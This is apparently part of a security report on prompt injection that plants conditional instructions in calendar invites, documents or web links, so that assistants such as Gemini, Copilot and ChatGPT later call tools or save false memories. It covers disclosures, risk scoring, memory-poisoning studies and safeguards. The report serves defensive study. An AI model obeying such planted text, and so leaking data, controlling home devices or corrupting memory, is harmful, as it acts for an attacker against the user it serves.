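According to Embrace The Red, Rehberger reported the memory problem in December 2024, more than a year after reporting the underlying technique, and published it in February 2025. Google classed it as an abuse-related risk with low likelihood and low impact, but left open whether the product team would fix it.

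### The 14 scenarios of 2025

Nassi and colleagues reported their attacks to Google on 22 February 2025 and published them that August. They wanted to show that an attacker needs no expertise in AI, only an ordinary computer and the victim's email address. In most of their tests, the entry point was the title of a calendar invitation, which Gemini read when the user asked about the week's events. A short message from the user afterwards, such as a thank-you, triggered the action.

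The table shows when each action took place and how the paper rates its risk.

| Scenario | When the action took place | Risk rating |
|---|---|---|
| Reading out abuse | Unclear: the planted condition was a later message, but the paper describes the abuse as part of the calendar summary | High |
| Promoting an investment | After the user's thanks, as text only | Medium |
| Phishing | No separate test; inferred from the investment case | Very high |
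| Saving disinformation in memory | No new test; taken from Embrace The Red | Low |
| Deleting or adding a calendar event | After a later message | Medium |
| Opening windows at home | After the user's thanks | Critical |
| Switching on the boiler | After the user's thanks | High |
| Switching on the lights | After the user's thanks | High |
| Downloading a file to the phone | After the user's thanks | Medium |
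| Finding the user's location | After the user's thanks | High |
| Streaming the user's video through Zoom | After the user's thanks | Critical |
| Leaking meeting titles | After the user's thanks | Very high |
| Leaking email subjects | After the user's thanks | Critical |
| Spreading from one user to the next as a worm | No test; inferred from the email case | Critical |

Nine of the 14 scenarios use delayed tool invocation: the calendar change, the three home devices, the download, the location, the video and the two leaks. In the investment case, Gemini also waited for the user to say thanks, but it then wrote a recommendation instead of calling a tool. The paper counts all 14 scenarios as demonstrated, although the memory, phishing and worm cases are based on someone else's test or on reasoning from another result.

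Rehberger's first test did not leak data, but later tests did. Gemini could open a web address in the phone's browser, and in one test this sent the titles of six meetings to an outside site that recorded them. Gemini could also control things outside the chat, such as a window in someone's home. Either ability would have been enough to cause the high impact that Embrace The Red warned about in 2024.

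Google met the researchers in March 2025 and asked for 90 days to develop fixes. In a June statement to them, it listed more confirmation prompts for sensitive actions, stricter handling of web addresses and better classifiers for detecting planted instructions. Google also said it had rerun the study's prompts, with many variations, to check the fixes. It called the techniques "theoretical", although the researchers had filmed the attacks on working accounts. It also credited the researchers with helping it find and stop a new kind of attack.

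### Gemini after Google's changes

SafeBreach, the security company where Yair works, tested Gemini's new defences and published the results in June 2026. This time the tests mainly targeted Gemini's voice assistant, and the attack arrived in a notification from a messaging app such as WhatsApp or Slack. Gemini refused every time the researcher tried the plain form of delayed tool invocation. With a variant, the researcher still obtained what looked like the user's consent, though the user had not knowingly given it.

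The attacks produced most of the earlier results, such as opening a window and streaming the user's video. Gemini also saved a false name for the user and scheduled a task to read their recent messages every evening. SafeBreach reported the findings on 17 August 2025. On 14 November, Google confirmed that improvements to its content classifier had mitigated both the injections and the delayed tool calls.

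SafeBreach also disclosed that the original delayed method from the earlier research had worked on Gemini's other tools but had never made Gemini save a memory or schedule a recurring action. The researcher suspected that Google applied a stricter check to those features. Nassi and colleagues had not mentioned these failed attempts and said only that someone else had already demonstrated the memory case.

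This makes the February 2025 memory result harder to interpret. Google may have tightened the memory tool after Rehberger's report in December 2024, or an uploaded document may have worked where a calendar title did not. Either way, his demonstration is weak evidence about how Gemini's memory behaves now.

Google's fixes also left at least one other gap. The website ai-era.pages.dev has published notes based on a transcript of Rehberger's March 2026 talk at the security conference [un]prompted. According to the notes, *Your Agent Works for Me Now* (2026), a document caused Gemini to play a spoken message through a Google Home speaker in a later turn, despite the changes that followed the 2025 paper. The notes list the case as reported to Google but give no date for a fix. The security company Thinkst's abstract of the talk confirms that it covered delayed tool invocation and previously undisclosed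 attacks on Gemini and Copilot, but doesn't describe the speaker test.

The refusals that SafeBreach recorded are still good news for users, because the plain form of the attack needs only one document and one common word, and most of the earlier reports used it. But the number of attempts is not public, and refusals in all of five attempts would be much weaker evidence than refusals in all of five hundred.

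### Copilot

The main first-hand account is Embrace The Red's *Copirate 365 at DEF CON*, based on a talk that Rehberger gave in Singapore. It describes flaws in M365 Copilot and the consumer version of Copilot, covering delayed tool invocation, memory and a combined attack in which poisoned memory leads to continuing data theft. Rehberger reported the flaws to Microsoft in 2025. Microsoft has since patched them and assigned them the public vulnerability identifier CVE-2026-24299.

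According to the notes on his March talk, Copilot summarised a file and saved two memories, one with a false age and one with a standing instruction to run a simulator of an old home computer. Microsoft fixed this in December 2025. It's less clear whether the saves waited for a reply, because one part of the notes describes them as following from the summary and another lists them among the delayed calls. A companion page, ai-era.pages.dev's *Delayed Tool Invocation*, has a different list of four delayed cases, which omits Copilot.

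Chang and colleagues also described the M365 Copilot attack in which either a positive or a negative answer met the planted condition and could trigger an action. Their description and Rehberger's own account make it reasonable to treat Copilot as a second product on which researchers have shown delayed tool invocation, even if the two memories turn out to have been saved by immediate calls.

Microsoft now also uses the term "delayed tool invocation". Its *Guarding AI memory* (June 2026) gives a hypothetical example in which an assistant reads a hostile document and does nothing at first. Days later, a message in an unrelated conversation triggers the document's instruction, and the assistant changes its memory so that the attacker receives every update to the user's schedule. Unlike in the Gemini tests, the instruction outlasts the session in which the assistant read it.

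Microsoft describes two checks on what M365 Copilot saves. Classifiers scan for planted instructions and remove them before anything enters memory. On every explicit save, a second check called Task Adherence scans for signs that the assistant's tool use doesn't match its task. This second check would be more likely than the classifiers to stop a false fact like the one in Dana's memory.

### ChatGPT and Claude

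Rehberger also showed a delayed tool call in ChatGPT. The attack entered through a document. When the user said "yes" after the summary, ChatGPT changed the user's personalisation settings, switching its style to "quirky". According to ai-era.pages.dev, OpenAI classed the report as a guardrail problem rather than a security vulnerability and passed it to the team responsible for safety behaviour.

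The result is mild, but it may be a poor measure of ChatGPT's overall exposure. Rehberger noted that ChatGPT didn't seem to have a same-turn control like Gemini's. If he is right, an attacker has less reason to delay the tool call, because the assistant might act as soon as it reads the content.

Rehberger's earlier tests fit that explanation. In Embrace The Red's *Automatic Tool Invocation when Browsing with ChatGPT* (2024), web pages caused ChatGPT to save new memories, delete the existing ones and create an image based on what it had stored about the user. Rehberger found that the attacks on memory worked nearly every time, although OpenAI had already blocked an older version. ChatGPT made each call while processing the page, without another message from the user, so these attacks don't count as delayed tool invocation. But losing every saved memory is worse than a quirky tone, and someone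 comparing products only by delayed attacks could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT was safer than Gemini in 2024.

Other reports involve storage but no reply trigger. The CoSnitch flaws in Copilot Personal let a link start a query in the user's signed-in session and reach their connected email, calendar and files. According to PointGuard AI's *CoSnitch Makes Copilot Leak Data and Remember Attackers*, web content could also save an attacker's instructions in memory by a separate route. Researchers reported the flaws to Microsoft in December 2025, and Microsoft patched them before the details became public. Ending the user's sessions didn't necessarily remove the saved instructions.

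*Gemini Search Personalization Model* (2025), by the security company Tenable, describes a comparable problem in Google's product. A malicious web page could add entries to the user's search history, which Gemini read to personalise its answers. These entries could cause Gemini to leak the user's location and saved information. Tenable rated the flaw as medium severity. The planted text had no effect until Gemini loaded the history, but the user did not have to type a particular word to trigger it.

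There appears to be no first-hand public report of delayed tool invocation against Claude. That is only slight evidence that Claude resists the technique. Researchers may have tested Claude less, and failed attempts can go unpublished for more than a year, as the SafeBreach post shows.

How each company classified these reports affects who hears about them. A corporate security team that follows the public list of vulnerabilities would find an entry for Rehberger's Copilot flaws, but probably none for his Gemini work, which Google treated as abuse, or for the ChatGPT settings change. PromptRiskDB's *Planting Instructions for Delayed Automatic AI Agent Tool Invocation*, a copy of MITRE's case record on the first Gemini attack, has no linked vulnerability number. A product may therefore have no entries because its company files such problems elsewhere.

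### How the 2025 paper calculates likelihood

Nassi and colleagues adapted a method car makers use to assess security threats. They score an attack from 0 to 3 on six factors and take the average. A higher score means the attack is easier. They then estimate what an attacker would need if Google adopted a combination of safeguards they propose.

| Factor | Without the proposed safeguards | With them |
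|---|---|---|
| Equipment | 3 (a laptop or phone) | 1 (a cluster of specialised processors) |
| Expertise | 2 (a computing graduate) | 1 (an AI expert) |
| Window of opportunity | 3 (any time) | 3 (any time) |
| Knowledge | 2 (the user's email address) | 0 (how the assistant's safeguards work) |
| Preparation time | 3 (less than a day) | 0 (several months) |
| User interaction | 2 (a frequent action) | 2 (a frequent action) |

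For most of the attacks, the first score is:

(3 + 2 + 3 + 2 + 3 + 2) / 6 = 15 / 6 = 2.5

The paper calls anything from 2.4 upwards "very likely". With the safeguards, the score is:

(1 + 1 + 3 + 0 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 7 / 6 ≈ 1.17

Scores from 0.6 up to 1.2 count as "unlikely".

These are the researchers' judgements of how easy an attack would be. Nobody counted attacks or tested how often a user's thanks led to a tool call. The six factors also leave out how often the assistant refuses, so an attack that works once in 20 attempts can get the same score as one that works every time.

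Both results are also close to a boundary between labels. If one factor in the first column were a point lower, the average would be 2.33 and the label would change to "likely". If one factor in the second column were a point higher, the average would be 1.33 and the label would be "moderately likely". The second change matters more because the paper combines likelihood with impact to rate risk. An attack with critical impact is a medium risk if it is unlikely and a high risk if it is moderately likely. A single point can therefore determine whether the risk of strangers opening someone's windows is medium or high with the safeguards in place.

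SafeBreach's later work gives some reason to doubt the second column. The researcher got past Google's new check without knowing how Google had built it. As a rough exercise, suppose the variant needed an AI expert and months of preparation, but only ordinary equipment and the user's contact details. Its score would be:

(3 + 1 + 3 + 2 + 0 + 2) / 6 = 11 / 6 ≈ 1.83

That counts as "likely". Google's safeguards differed somewhat from those in the paper, so this doesn't refute the estimate of 1.17, but it does suggest that new safeguards hindered attackers less than the researchers expected. Google has since addressed the variant.

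Nassi and colleagues' headline figure, that 73% of the threats pose a high to critical risk, also needs a small correction. They list four critical, two very high and four high risks, which makes 10 out of 14, or 71%. The 73% may come from counting the Zoom attack twice, as 11 out of 15, because the paper's table gives two entry points for it, an invitation and an email. The difference hardly affects the argument, but either percentage depends on which scenarios the researchers chose, and adding more minor ones would lower it without making anyone safer.

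### The dispute over memory

Google judged both the likelihood and the impact of the memory issue to be low. The 2025 paper also rates the overall risk as low, but it scores the likelihood as very likely and the impact as negligible. The two ratings differ on likelihood, but they may be measuring different things. The paper measures how easily someone could carry out the attack, while Google may have been estimating how often anyone would, although Embrace The Red gives no scale or reasoning for Google's rating.

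The paper's low rating is also less certain than the others, because the text describes the effect on the user's state of mind as minor, while the table lists it as negligible. A very likely attack with a minor impact would be a medium risk under the paper's own rules.

Both assessments depend heavily on what the false memory contains. A wrong nickname or age is a nuisance, but Dana's entry about the travel agency could cost her money, and she might never connect the loss to a conversation about a trade fair. On the paper's scale for financial loss to a private user, $100 to $1,000 is moderate and $1,000 to $10,000 is severe. If the attack was as easy as assumed in the paper, the risk would be high for an overcharge of $500 and very high for one of $5,000.

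Embrace The Red similarly argues that the effect on an individual can be significant even if the attack is rare. Google has to set priorities across all its users, so a low rating may make sense for deciding which bug to fix first, but it is a poor guide for a company whose assistant remembers suppliers, bank details or medical needs. That company should base its own rating on the worst entry an attacker could plausibly save, not the harmless one a researcher chose for a demonstration.

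### What a demonstration can establish

Nassi and colleagues ran all their experiments on their own Gemini accounts so that nobody else would be affected. This was responsible, but it meant the researchers were both attacker and victim. They knew what they had planted and which reply would trigger it. A real user might notice something strange in the summary, close the chat, or check the memory notice that Gemini displayed. The tests can't show how many people would do so.

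The evidence for the Workspace attack goes slightly beyond Rehberger's own report. According to ai-era.pages.dev, Google's security team reproduced the attack after he sent them an email that contained it. This confirms that the flaw wasn't specific to his account. But the staff were expecting the email, so the test doesn't show whether the attack would work on an unsuspecting user.

If a user accepts calendar events only from known senders, a stranger's invitation may not be added automatically. Nassi and colleagues expect most people to keep the default setting instead, and note that a spouse, boss or former friend may already count as known. Their attacks could open other apps only on Android. In SafeBreach's Zoom demonstration, the researcher had configured the test phone so that a real web address led to his own server. This was a fair way to show the possible effects without changing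 a public website, but a real attacker would have had to control a suitable address.

A video shows that an attack worked at least once on the version then in use, but not how often it succeeds. These products change often, so a result from one month may not hold in the next. Buyers can't get a probability for a risk calculation from these reports, which are most useful as a list of things to test in the current version.

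MITRE's ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems, has an entry on delayed execution, which MITRE describes as a way to get past same-turn controls. PromptRiskDB, a third-party site that republishes the catalogue, lists the technique as "demonstrated" with no linked mitigations. This means only that nobody had linked a mitigation to the entry, since Google had already changed Gemini in response to this kind of attack. The case record for Rehberger's Gemini test is labelled an "exercise" because it documents research rather than an attack on a real victim.

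### Evidence of real misuse

No public report describes a confirmed case of a criminal or company using delayed tool invocation against an unsuspecting user. Such a case could easily go unnoticed, because a false memory looks like any other and the conversation that produced it contains a real "yes" from the user.

There is better evidence that people want to poison assistants' memories. Microsoft's *AI Recommendation Poisoning* (February 2026) reports that companies have hidden instructions in the "Summarize with AI" buttons on their websites. Clicking the button opens the user's assistant with a prepared prompt that asks for a summary but also tries to make the assistant remember the company as one to recommend. Microsoft gives the example of a finance chief who clicks such a button on a blog post and, weeks later, receives biased advice about cloud providers.

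The example is invented, but Microsoft found real attempts by analysing public web patterns and signals from Defender, its security software. The security company Aviatrix summarises the figures as more than 50 different prompts from 31 companies in 14 industries over 60 days. Giorgio Severi and Noam Kochavi, who worked on the research, explain in the Microsoft Threat Intelligence Podcast that these companies want to influence an assistant's recommendations over time, not to cause immediate damage. Microsoft found links for several popular assistants, including Copilot, ChatGPT and Claude, and noted that the links' effectiveness varies between products.

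In these attempts, the assistant receives the instruction as soon as the user clicks the link, and the user doesn't have to say "yes" in a later turn. The link puts the prepared prompt where the user's own words normally go, so a check that looks only for untrusted documents would miss it unless the application also treated text supplied by a link as untrusted.

The figures count attempts, so they don't show how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or whether anyone bought something as a result. But they make it harder to assume that memory poisoning is unlikely. When Google made its rating, the public evidence was mostly researchers planting trivial false details, such as ages and nicknames, in their own assistants' memories. A year later, dozens of businesses were trying to alter the memories of strangers' assistants for ordinary commercial reasons, and they might want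 to plant entries like the false one in Dana's memory.

Such companies may have little reason to use a delayed trigger, since a button that works at once is simpler and doesn't depend on a second message. The delayed form would become more attractive if assistants started to block memory saves from prepared prompts but accepted any later "yes" as approval. A company assessing its own assistant should treat unwanted memory saves as a present threat and test the delayed form as one way they could happen, without assuming that it is already common.

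## When the planted instruction is saved for later sessions

The false sentence about a travel agency in Dana's saved memories does harm only if it returns to the context in a later session and the model bases a booking on it. Three studies from 2026 measured these later steps, mostly with simulated tools. Their results suggest that the subject of the user's request plays much of the role in triggering a saved entry that a word like "yes" plays within a session.

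### Saving, retrieval and use

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide the attack into three stages. The assistant has to save the planted entry, the application has to bring the entry into the context of a later session, and the model has to act on it there. Each stage has an indicator I, which is 1 if the attack passes it and 0 if not:

Attack success = I_save × I_retrieve × I_use

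Over many attempts, the attack's success rate is the fraction of planted instructions that are saved, times the fraction of saved instructions that are retrieved, times the fraction of retrieved instructions that are used. If any of these fractions is zero, the success rate is zero.

The assistant may save the instruction by calling a memory tool itself, as Dana's did, or a separate memory manager may read each exchange afterwards and decide what to keep. In the second design, the assistant makes no memory call, so a guardrail on its memory tool would have nothing to block. The manager in these tests received the user's request and the assistant's answer but not the document, so hostile text could reach it only through the answer, just as the condition in Dana's document reached the second turn through the summary.

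The team tested six models on 700 pairs, each with a document and a planted goal. In 500 pairs, the goal was to change what the assistant said, for example by making it favour a brand. In the other 200, which the table covers, the goal was to change what an agent did with its tools. The models saved memories with their own memory tool, and a small separate model chose which ones to retrieve. Half of the later requests were on a subject close to the planted goal.

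| Model | Saved | Retrieved, related request | Used, related request | Retrieved, unrelated request | Used, unrelated request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 97.0% | 98% | 83% | 13% | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 91.5% | 96% | 79% | 13% | 13% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6.5% | 94% | 60% | 14% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 67.0% | 95% | 89% | 13% | 17% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 81.0% | 95% | 82% | 18% | 12% |
| DeepSeek-v4 | 88.5% | 95% | 80% | 15% | 11% |

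The saving rates apply to a determined attacker, because the researchers had optimised the hostile text using models' responses. With a simpler text from earlier work, GPT-5.5 saved 2.5% of the same goals, but DeepSeek-v4 still saved 59.5%.

The rates also don't measure delayed saves. The model saved each entry in the same turn it handled the document, so a same-turn rule on the memory tool would have blocked those calls. Retrieval and use don't depend on how the entry got into memory, so the retrieval and use results are more relevant to Dana.

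Claude Sonnet 4.6 differed from the other models mainly in what it saved. When it didn't save an agent goal, it often told the user that the document contained an instruction it wouldn't follow, whereas the other models usually answered the question without mentioning the instruction. But once a planted memory was in its context, Claude acted on it in 60% of related tasks. A company that switched to Claude and kept its old memories would get little benefit from Claude's caution about saving new ones.

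Goals that involved leaking data were among the hardest to get into memory, but once they were saved, every model carried them out more often than most other kinds of goals. GPT-5.5 did so in 51% of tasks and Gemini in 67%. A model's refusal to save an instruction therefore doesn't reliably predict how it will act on one that is already saved.

The researchers also tried some attacks by hand on the public websites. ChatGPT and Claude each saved the planted memory in 24 of 25 attempts, and Kimi in 22 of 25. These attacks had already succeeded in the simulated tests, which is why Claude's result can be so far above the 6.5% in the table. The checks show that the simulated results carried over to real products at the saving stage. They don't measure how often a new attack would succeed or what the products did with the memories later.

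### Retrieval as a trigger

Across both kinds of goal, the memory manager retrieved the planted entry for 90–98% of related requests and 3–18% of unrelated ones. The sentence about the travel agency will probably be in the context if Dana asks for help with a trip, but probably not if she asks for help with a spreadsheet. Retrieval doesn't depend on her typing a particular word, so the attacker doesn't have to guess one.

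For GPT-5.5's agent goals, multiplying the three rates gives:

Related requests: 0.915 × 0.96 × 0.79 ≈ 69%

Unrelated requests: 0.915 × 0.13 × 0.13 ≈ 1.5%

These two products are approximations because the three rates come from separate tests. Pulipaka and colleagues also followed individual entries through all three stages and got 65% and 2%. In that calculation, GPT-5.5 saved fewer entries, 79% for the related half and 85% for the unrelated half, which accounts for most of the difference in the first figure. An appendix gives slightly different retrieval rates for GPT-5.5, 98% and 19%, which would change the products to about 71% and 2.3%.

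Multiplying the rates can mislead more seriously when they depend on each other. For Gemini on unrelated requests, it gives about 1.5%, but the end-to-end figure is 5%. When the manager picked a planted memory for a supposedly unrelated task, Gemini used it about 42% of the time, not 17%. Perhaps the memories it picked were related to the tasks in ways the researchers missed when labeling them. The 42% comes from only about five cases out of twelve, so it could easily change in a larger test.

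The topic of conversation affects the model's behaviour as well as the search. The researchers call their explanation "contextual assimilation", meaning that a planted memory works best when it looks like a useful detail about the user or the task. An entry about which agency Dana's company uses looks like something a helpful assistant should consider when she books a flight, but the model has no reason to mention it in a conversation about a spreadsheet.

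### Assistants that load every memory

Some assistants put all of the user's memories into the context of every session. Pulipaka and colleagues say ChatGPT and OpenClaw, an open-source agent, work this way, though vendors can change this.

When an assistant loads every memory, the retrieval rate is 100%, so only the saving and use stages can stop the attack. This makes little difference for related requests, because selective retrieval would nearly always have found the entry. GPT-5.5's end-to-end rate for agent goals was 62% with every memory loaded and 65% with the memory manager. For unrelated requests, loading every memory raised its rate from 2% to 11%. The rates for GPT-5.4, Gemini and Kimi also rose, from 3–5% to 7–11%. Claude's rate stayed at 0%, but it had saved so few entries that this result is little evidence about the later stages.

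Loading every memory therefore removes one barrier, and the one that remains is the model's tendency to ignore irrelevant memories. That tendency is fairly strong in a single task, but the planted entry tests it again in every session until someone deletes the entry.

Selective retrieval isn't always much of a barrier either. Many systems compare the meaning of the request with each memory and return the k closest matches, however poor those matches are. In the team's tests on stores of 40 to 60 memories, cutting k from 15 to 5 lowered the retrieval rate for unrelated requests from 34–44% to 3–6% for entries meant to change what an assistant said. For entries meant to change what an agent did, the rate stayed at 98–99% even with k = 5, apparently because instructions about using tools resemble one another. Such a system would behave almost like one that loads every memory, as would any system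 with a fixed k if the user had fewer than k memories.

The paper's end-to-end estimates for that design are 10–28% for unrelated agent tasks in the four models other than Claude. The upper end is probably too high because the researchers didn't measure how often models used the memory in this design. Instead, they used the rate for memories that the stricter manager had selected. The results with every memory loaded, 7–11%, are a better guide because the search returned the entry almost every time.

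### Whether a generic "yes" can work in a later session

Suppose an attacker saves a conditional instruction with "yes" as its trigger phrase. If the assistant loads every memory into its context, Dana could trigger the instruction by answering "yes" to a question in any conversation. In a selective system, the application has to retrieve the instruction first, and a one-word reply gives the search very little to match. Some systems search only once, using the request that opens the session, so a later "yes" doesn't affect retrieval. Even a generic trigger then depends on the topic, because Dana's opening request has to bring the instruction into the context before she says "yes".

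The studies tested requests with a subject, not one-word replies, but their rates for unrelated tasks allow a rough calculation. Suppose the instruction is already in Dana's memory and she has s later sessions of five turns each on other subjects. With the earlier illustrative chance of 0.2 per turn, she types "yes" at least once in about 67% of sessions. Let r be the share of sessions in which the application loads the instruction, and q the chance that the model acts when the instruction and the "yes" are both present. The chance of at least one success is:

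P = 1 − (1 − 0.67 × r × q)^s

With GPT-5.5's rates for unrelated agent tasks (r = 0.13 and q = 0.13), the result over ten sessions is about 11%. If the assistant loads every memory, r = 1 and the result rises to about 60%.

The value of q is the weakest part of this calculation. A model may be more willing to act when the user's word exactly meets a stated condition, or less willing because the action has nothing to do with the conversation. The calculation also assumes that sessions are independent, which they aren't. If Dana uses her assistant only for spreadsheets, the entry might never come up. But the calculation shows why saving an instruction helps an attacker who relies on a common word, since the instruction can remain in memory through every session Dana opens and even a small chance of success in each one adds up.

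But an attacker has little need for a generic trigger in the later session, because a topical one, such as Dana's next trip request, works so well.

### Saving an instruction without acting on it

Leong (2026), in *Injection-Execution Dissociation*, examined saving the planted instruction separately from acting on it. The study covered 29 endpoints (specific model versions that developers access through a vendor's interface) from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Leong ran each endpoint ten times and extended four of them to 40 runs. The October 2026 version of the paper corrects a fault in the memory tool that had made the attack look less successful in an earlier version.

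Each run had four sessions. In the first, the user asked the agent to find compliance rules in a document collection and save them. One of the documents was a false rule requiring the agent to send copies of outgoing email to the attacker. Two harmless sessions followed. In the fourth, the user asked the agent to review its saved policies and draft a status email. Asking for the review largely removed the chance that the attack would fail because the agent didn't retrieve the rule. Leong counted an entry as saved if it still included the attacker's address, and the attack as successful if the agent emailed that address or sent sensitive text to another unauthorised recipient.

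Seven endpoints leaked data in at least nine out of ten runs, another 11 did so less often, and the remaining 11 didn't leak anything. The Google and OpenAI endpoints usually acted on the instruction if they saved it. Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models mostly didn't save it, even though the user had asked them to save the rules, and no Anthropic endpoint leaked data in more than one of ten runs. The other study also found a low saving rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models weren't reliably safer. GPT-5 leaked data in one of ten runs, and its successor GPT-5.1 did so in all ten.

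The endpoints GPT-5.4, GPT-5.6-Sol and Claude Haiku 4.5 leaked nothing in 40 runs each. For GPT-5.4, this appears to contradict Pulipaka and colleagues, who found that it acted on planted memories in 83% of related agent tasks. The results probably differ because the user in Leong's test asked only for a draft. The three endpoints sent almost no email, but each leaked data in some runs of a follow-up test in which they were asked to send one. An entry can therefore seem harmless for months because nobody has asked the assistant for the kind of action the entry affects. If Dana only discusses possible trips with her assistant, she can't tell what it would do if she asked it to book one.

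The false rule also stayed in the searchable document collection throughout each run, so some of the leaks in the fourth session could have come from the agent rereading the document without using its memory. In separate tests that removed the agent's ability to recall its memories, some models did rebuild the instruction from the document. Clearing the assistant's memory would be of limited use while the original document was still searchable.

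### One entry over many sessions

Measuring how much damage an entry does over time takes more than one later session. For *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) built 155 sequences of tasks in office work, travel, banking and Slack messaging, each with three to 60 task sessions. In the standard test, they added hostile text once, to a tool result in the first session, and then let the agent continue with ordinary tasks. They repeated this with five open-source memory systems. The main tests used GPT-5.6-Luna both as the agent and inside the memory systems.

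The next table shows results for the 93 sequences that stayed within one field of work, with planted text that the researchers had optimised for each memory system. A later task counts as affected if the agent did what the attacker wanted while working on it.

| Memory system | What it keeps | Entry saved | Entry retrieved for later tasks | Later tasks affected | Sequences with at least one affected task |
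|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | Linked notes on each session | 97.9% | 93.4% | 44.0% | 71.0% |
| Graphiti | A graph of people, things and relations | 100% | 30.6% | 9.3% | 30.1% |
| Letta | A core that is always in context, plus searchable records | 95.7% | 72.2% | 46.3% | 50.5% |
| Mem0 | Short extracted facts | 77.4% | 71.7% | 21.0% | 39.8% |
| Memora | Facts linked to full records of sessions | 98.9% | 92.8% | 29.8% | 66.7% |

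With unoptimised text, the attack affected 8–21% of later tasks and at least one task in 15–46% of sequences. Optimising the text made some difference everywhere, but very little for Graphiti. For Letta, it tripled the share of affected tasks, mostly because the model acted on the entry more often once it was in the context.

Graphiti saved the hostile text every time but retrieved it for less than a third of later tasks. It kept full records of each session, but its searches returned short facts about how things were related. In one banking run that the researchers inspected, Graphiti had stored the hostile text word for word, but the facts it returned did not include it. Mem0 sometimes lost the text earlier, when it reduced a session to a few facts. Neither system was designed as a security filter, and both still let the attack through in many sequences.

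Memora, by contrast, could bring back hostile text that the search hadn't found. It links each extracted fact to the record of the session it came from, and the record may enter the context along with the fact. In one example, the search found a harmless fact, and the linked record contained the hostile text. In Dana's case, retrieving a correct memory of the fair's dates could bring back the whole conversation in which her assistant saved the false memory.

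The attack could also fail at first and succeed later. With Graphiti, the agent carried out the attacker's objective in the first session in 4% of sequences and in at least one later session in 30%. With A-MEM, the figures were 19% and 71%. Testing only the first session, when the agent read the hostile text, would have missed most of the successful attacks.

The results also varied by model. With Letta as the memory system, GLM-5.3-Flash had the planted entry in its context for every later task and acted on it in 15%. GPT-5.6-Luna had it for 72% of tasks and acted on it in 46%. Results for one model and memory system can't safely be applied to another combination.

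### How one entry becomes several

A memory system adds to its store after each session, so an agent that acts on a planted entry may create new entries about what it did. Yang and colleagues compared each system's memory before and after the first session, which let them distinguish the original entries from later ones. They also left retrieved memories out of the record each system saved after a session, so the hostile content could spread only through the agent's messages and actions or through the system's rewriting of older entries, not by direct copying.

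The planted instruction spread in all five systems. Among sessions in which the system retrieved any hostile content, later copies or descendants were present in 18–40% with unoptimised text and 37–63% with optimised text. The system usually retrieved the original too, but in up to 18% of these sessions it retrieved only the later entries.

The researchers suggest that several entries supporting the same instruction can make it look like an established requirement. In Dana's case, the new entries might even be true. If her assistant books one trip with the false agency, it may record that booking. The next time she travels, its memory will contain a false statement about company policy and a correct record of a trip that seems to support it. Anyone who deleted the false statement would have no obvious reason to delete the record.

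### Changes of subject and long histories

Another 31 sequences moved between all four fields of work while the agent kept a single memory. The attack worked less often outside the field it targeted, and retrieval explains only part of the difference. With A-MEM, the system retrieved hostile content for 82% of tasks in the target field and 66% of tasks elsewhere. When it was retrieved, the agent acted on it in 27% of the target-field tasks and 5% of the others. With Letta, retrieval barely changed outside the target field, but the rate of action fell from 66% to 12%. This supports the finding that an entry's topic affects whether the model acts on it as well as whether the search retrieves it.

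Most attacks weakened over time. In four systems, the share of affected tasks was lower after more than 30 sessions than in the first ten. With Letta, the share stayed at about 15% throughout, probably because the hostile text had reached Letta's core memory, which is always in the context.

The agents in these sequences started with empty memories, unlike an assistant that someone has used for a year. The team therefore reran the 31 mixed sequences after loading a history of harmless conversations, averaging 48 sessions. The paper doesn't state whether the mixed sequences used optimised text, so the two sets of figures below are best compared with each other rather than with the previous table.

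| Memory system | Retrieved for later tasks: no history | With history | Later tasks affected: no history | With history | Sequences affected: no history | With history |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A-MEM | 70.0% | 38.0% | 8.2% | 4.7% | 46.8% | 31.5% |
| Graphiti | 13.2% | 5.3% | 2.7% | 1.5% | 25.0% | 12.9% |
| Letta | 55.7% | 7.9% | 14.3% | 0.0% | 37.9% | 0.0% |
| Mem0 | 38.0% | 19.4% | 6.4% | 2.6% | 32.3% | 21.8% |
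| Memora | 74.4% | 44.2% | 8.4% | 5.3% | 60.5% | 45.2% |

The history had little effect on whether the systems saved the hostile text. It mainly made them retrieve the text less often, because they had many other entries to choose from. With A-MEM and Memora, the agent was about as likely as before to act on the text once it was in the context. Letta changed the most, going from the largest share of affected tasks to none. The researchers suggest that Letta's existing memories influenced what it added to the core, so it rarely stored the hostile text there permanently.

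For a user like Dana, a long history offers some protection, but less than the share of affected tasks implies. With Memora, the attack affected about one later task in 19, but it succeeded at least once in 45% of sequences. One success is enough for an attacker who wants a single payment or a single leaked file. New users are more exposed, since their assistants have few other memories to retrieve. In a separate test on the single-field sequences, the researchers added the hostile text halfway through instead of at the start. The share of affected tasks fell from 46% to 7% with Letta but rose slightly with Mem0, from 21% to 25%.

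## Choosing safeguards

Dana's false memory depended on four things: a memory tool, a stranger's text in the context, an application that no longer treated that text as suspect, and a "yes" that nobody checked against a specific proposal. A developer can remove any of them. It makes sense to start with measures that the application can enforce from its own records, and to leave until last those that depend on a model or a person spotting the attack.

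### Limit the tools

An assistant without a memory tool can't save a false memory, so a developer should ask which tools the assistant needs and when it needs them. Dana's application could offer the memory tool at the start of a session and withdraw it once the assistant opens a document from outside her company. Her "yes" would still meet the planted condition, but the model would have no memory tool to call. However, she would have to start a new session before asking the assistant to remember that she is going to the fair.

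The best evidence for removing tools comes from Leong, who compared six safeguards in 5,040 runs on nine open-weight models. Half of the runs included the false compliance rule that told the agent to copy outgoing email to an attacker. The models saved the rule every time, so the results show only whether a safeguard stopped them from acting on it later.

| Safeguard | What it does | Attack runs that leaked data, all nine models | The seven models with repeatable results |
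|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 88.6% | 99.6% |
| Request trimming | Removes parts of the user's request that seem irrelevant | 88.9% | 100% |
| Request filter | Searches the user's request for planted instructions | 88.9% | 100% |
| Document filter | Checks retrieved documents with a small classifier | 88.9% | 100% |
| Document judge | Checks retrieved documents with a small language model | 88.9% | 100% |
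| Prompt hardening | Adds four security rules to the system prompt | 77.8% | 100% |
| Removing recall | Takes away the tool that reads saved memories | 11.1% | 0% |

The last column is more reliable, because the other two models behaved differently when Leong tested them again. The false rule arrived in a document, so the two safeguards that checked the user's request never received it. The two that checked documents received it but didn't detect it.

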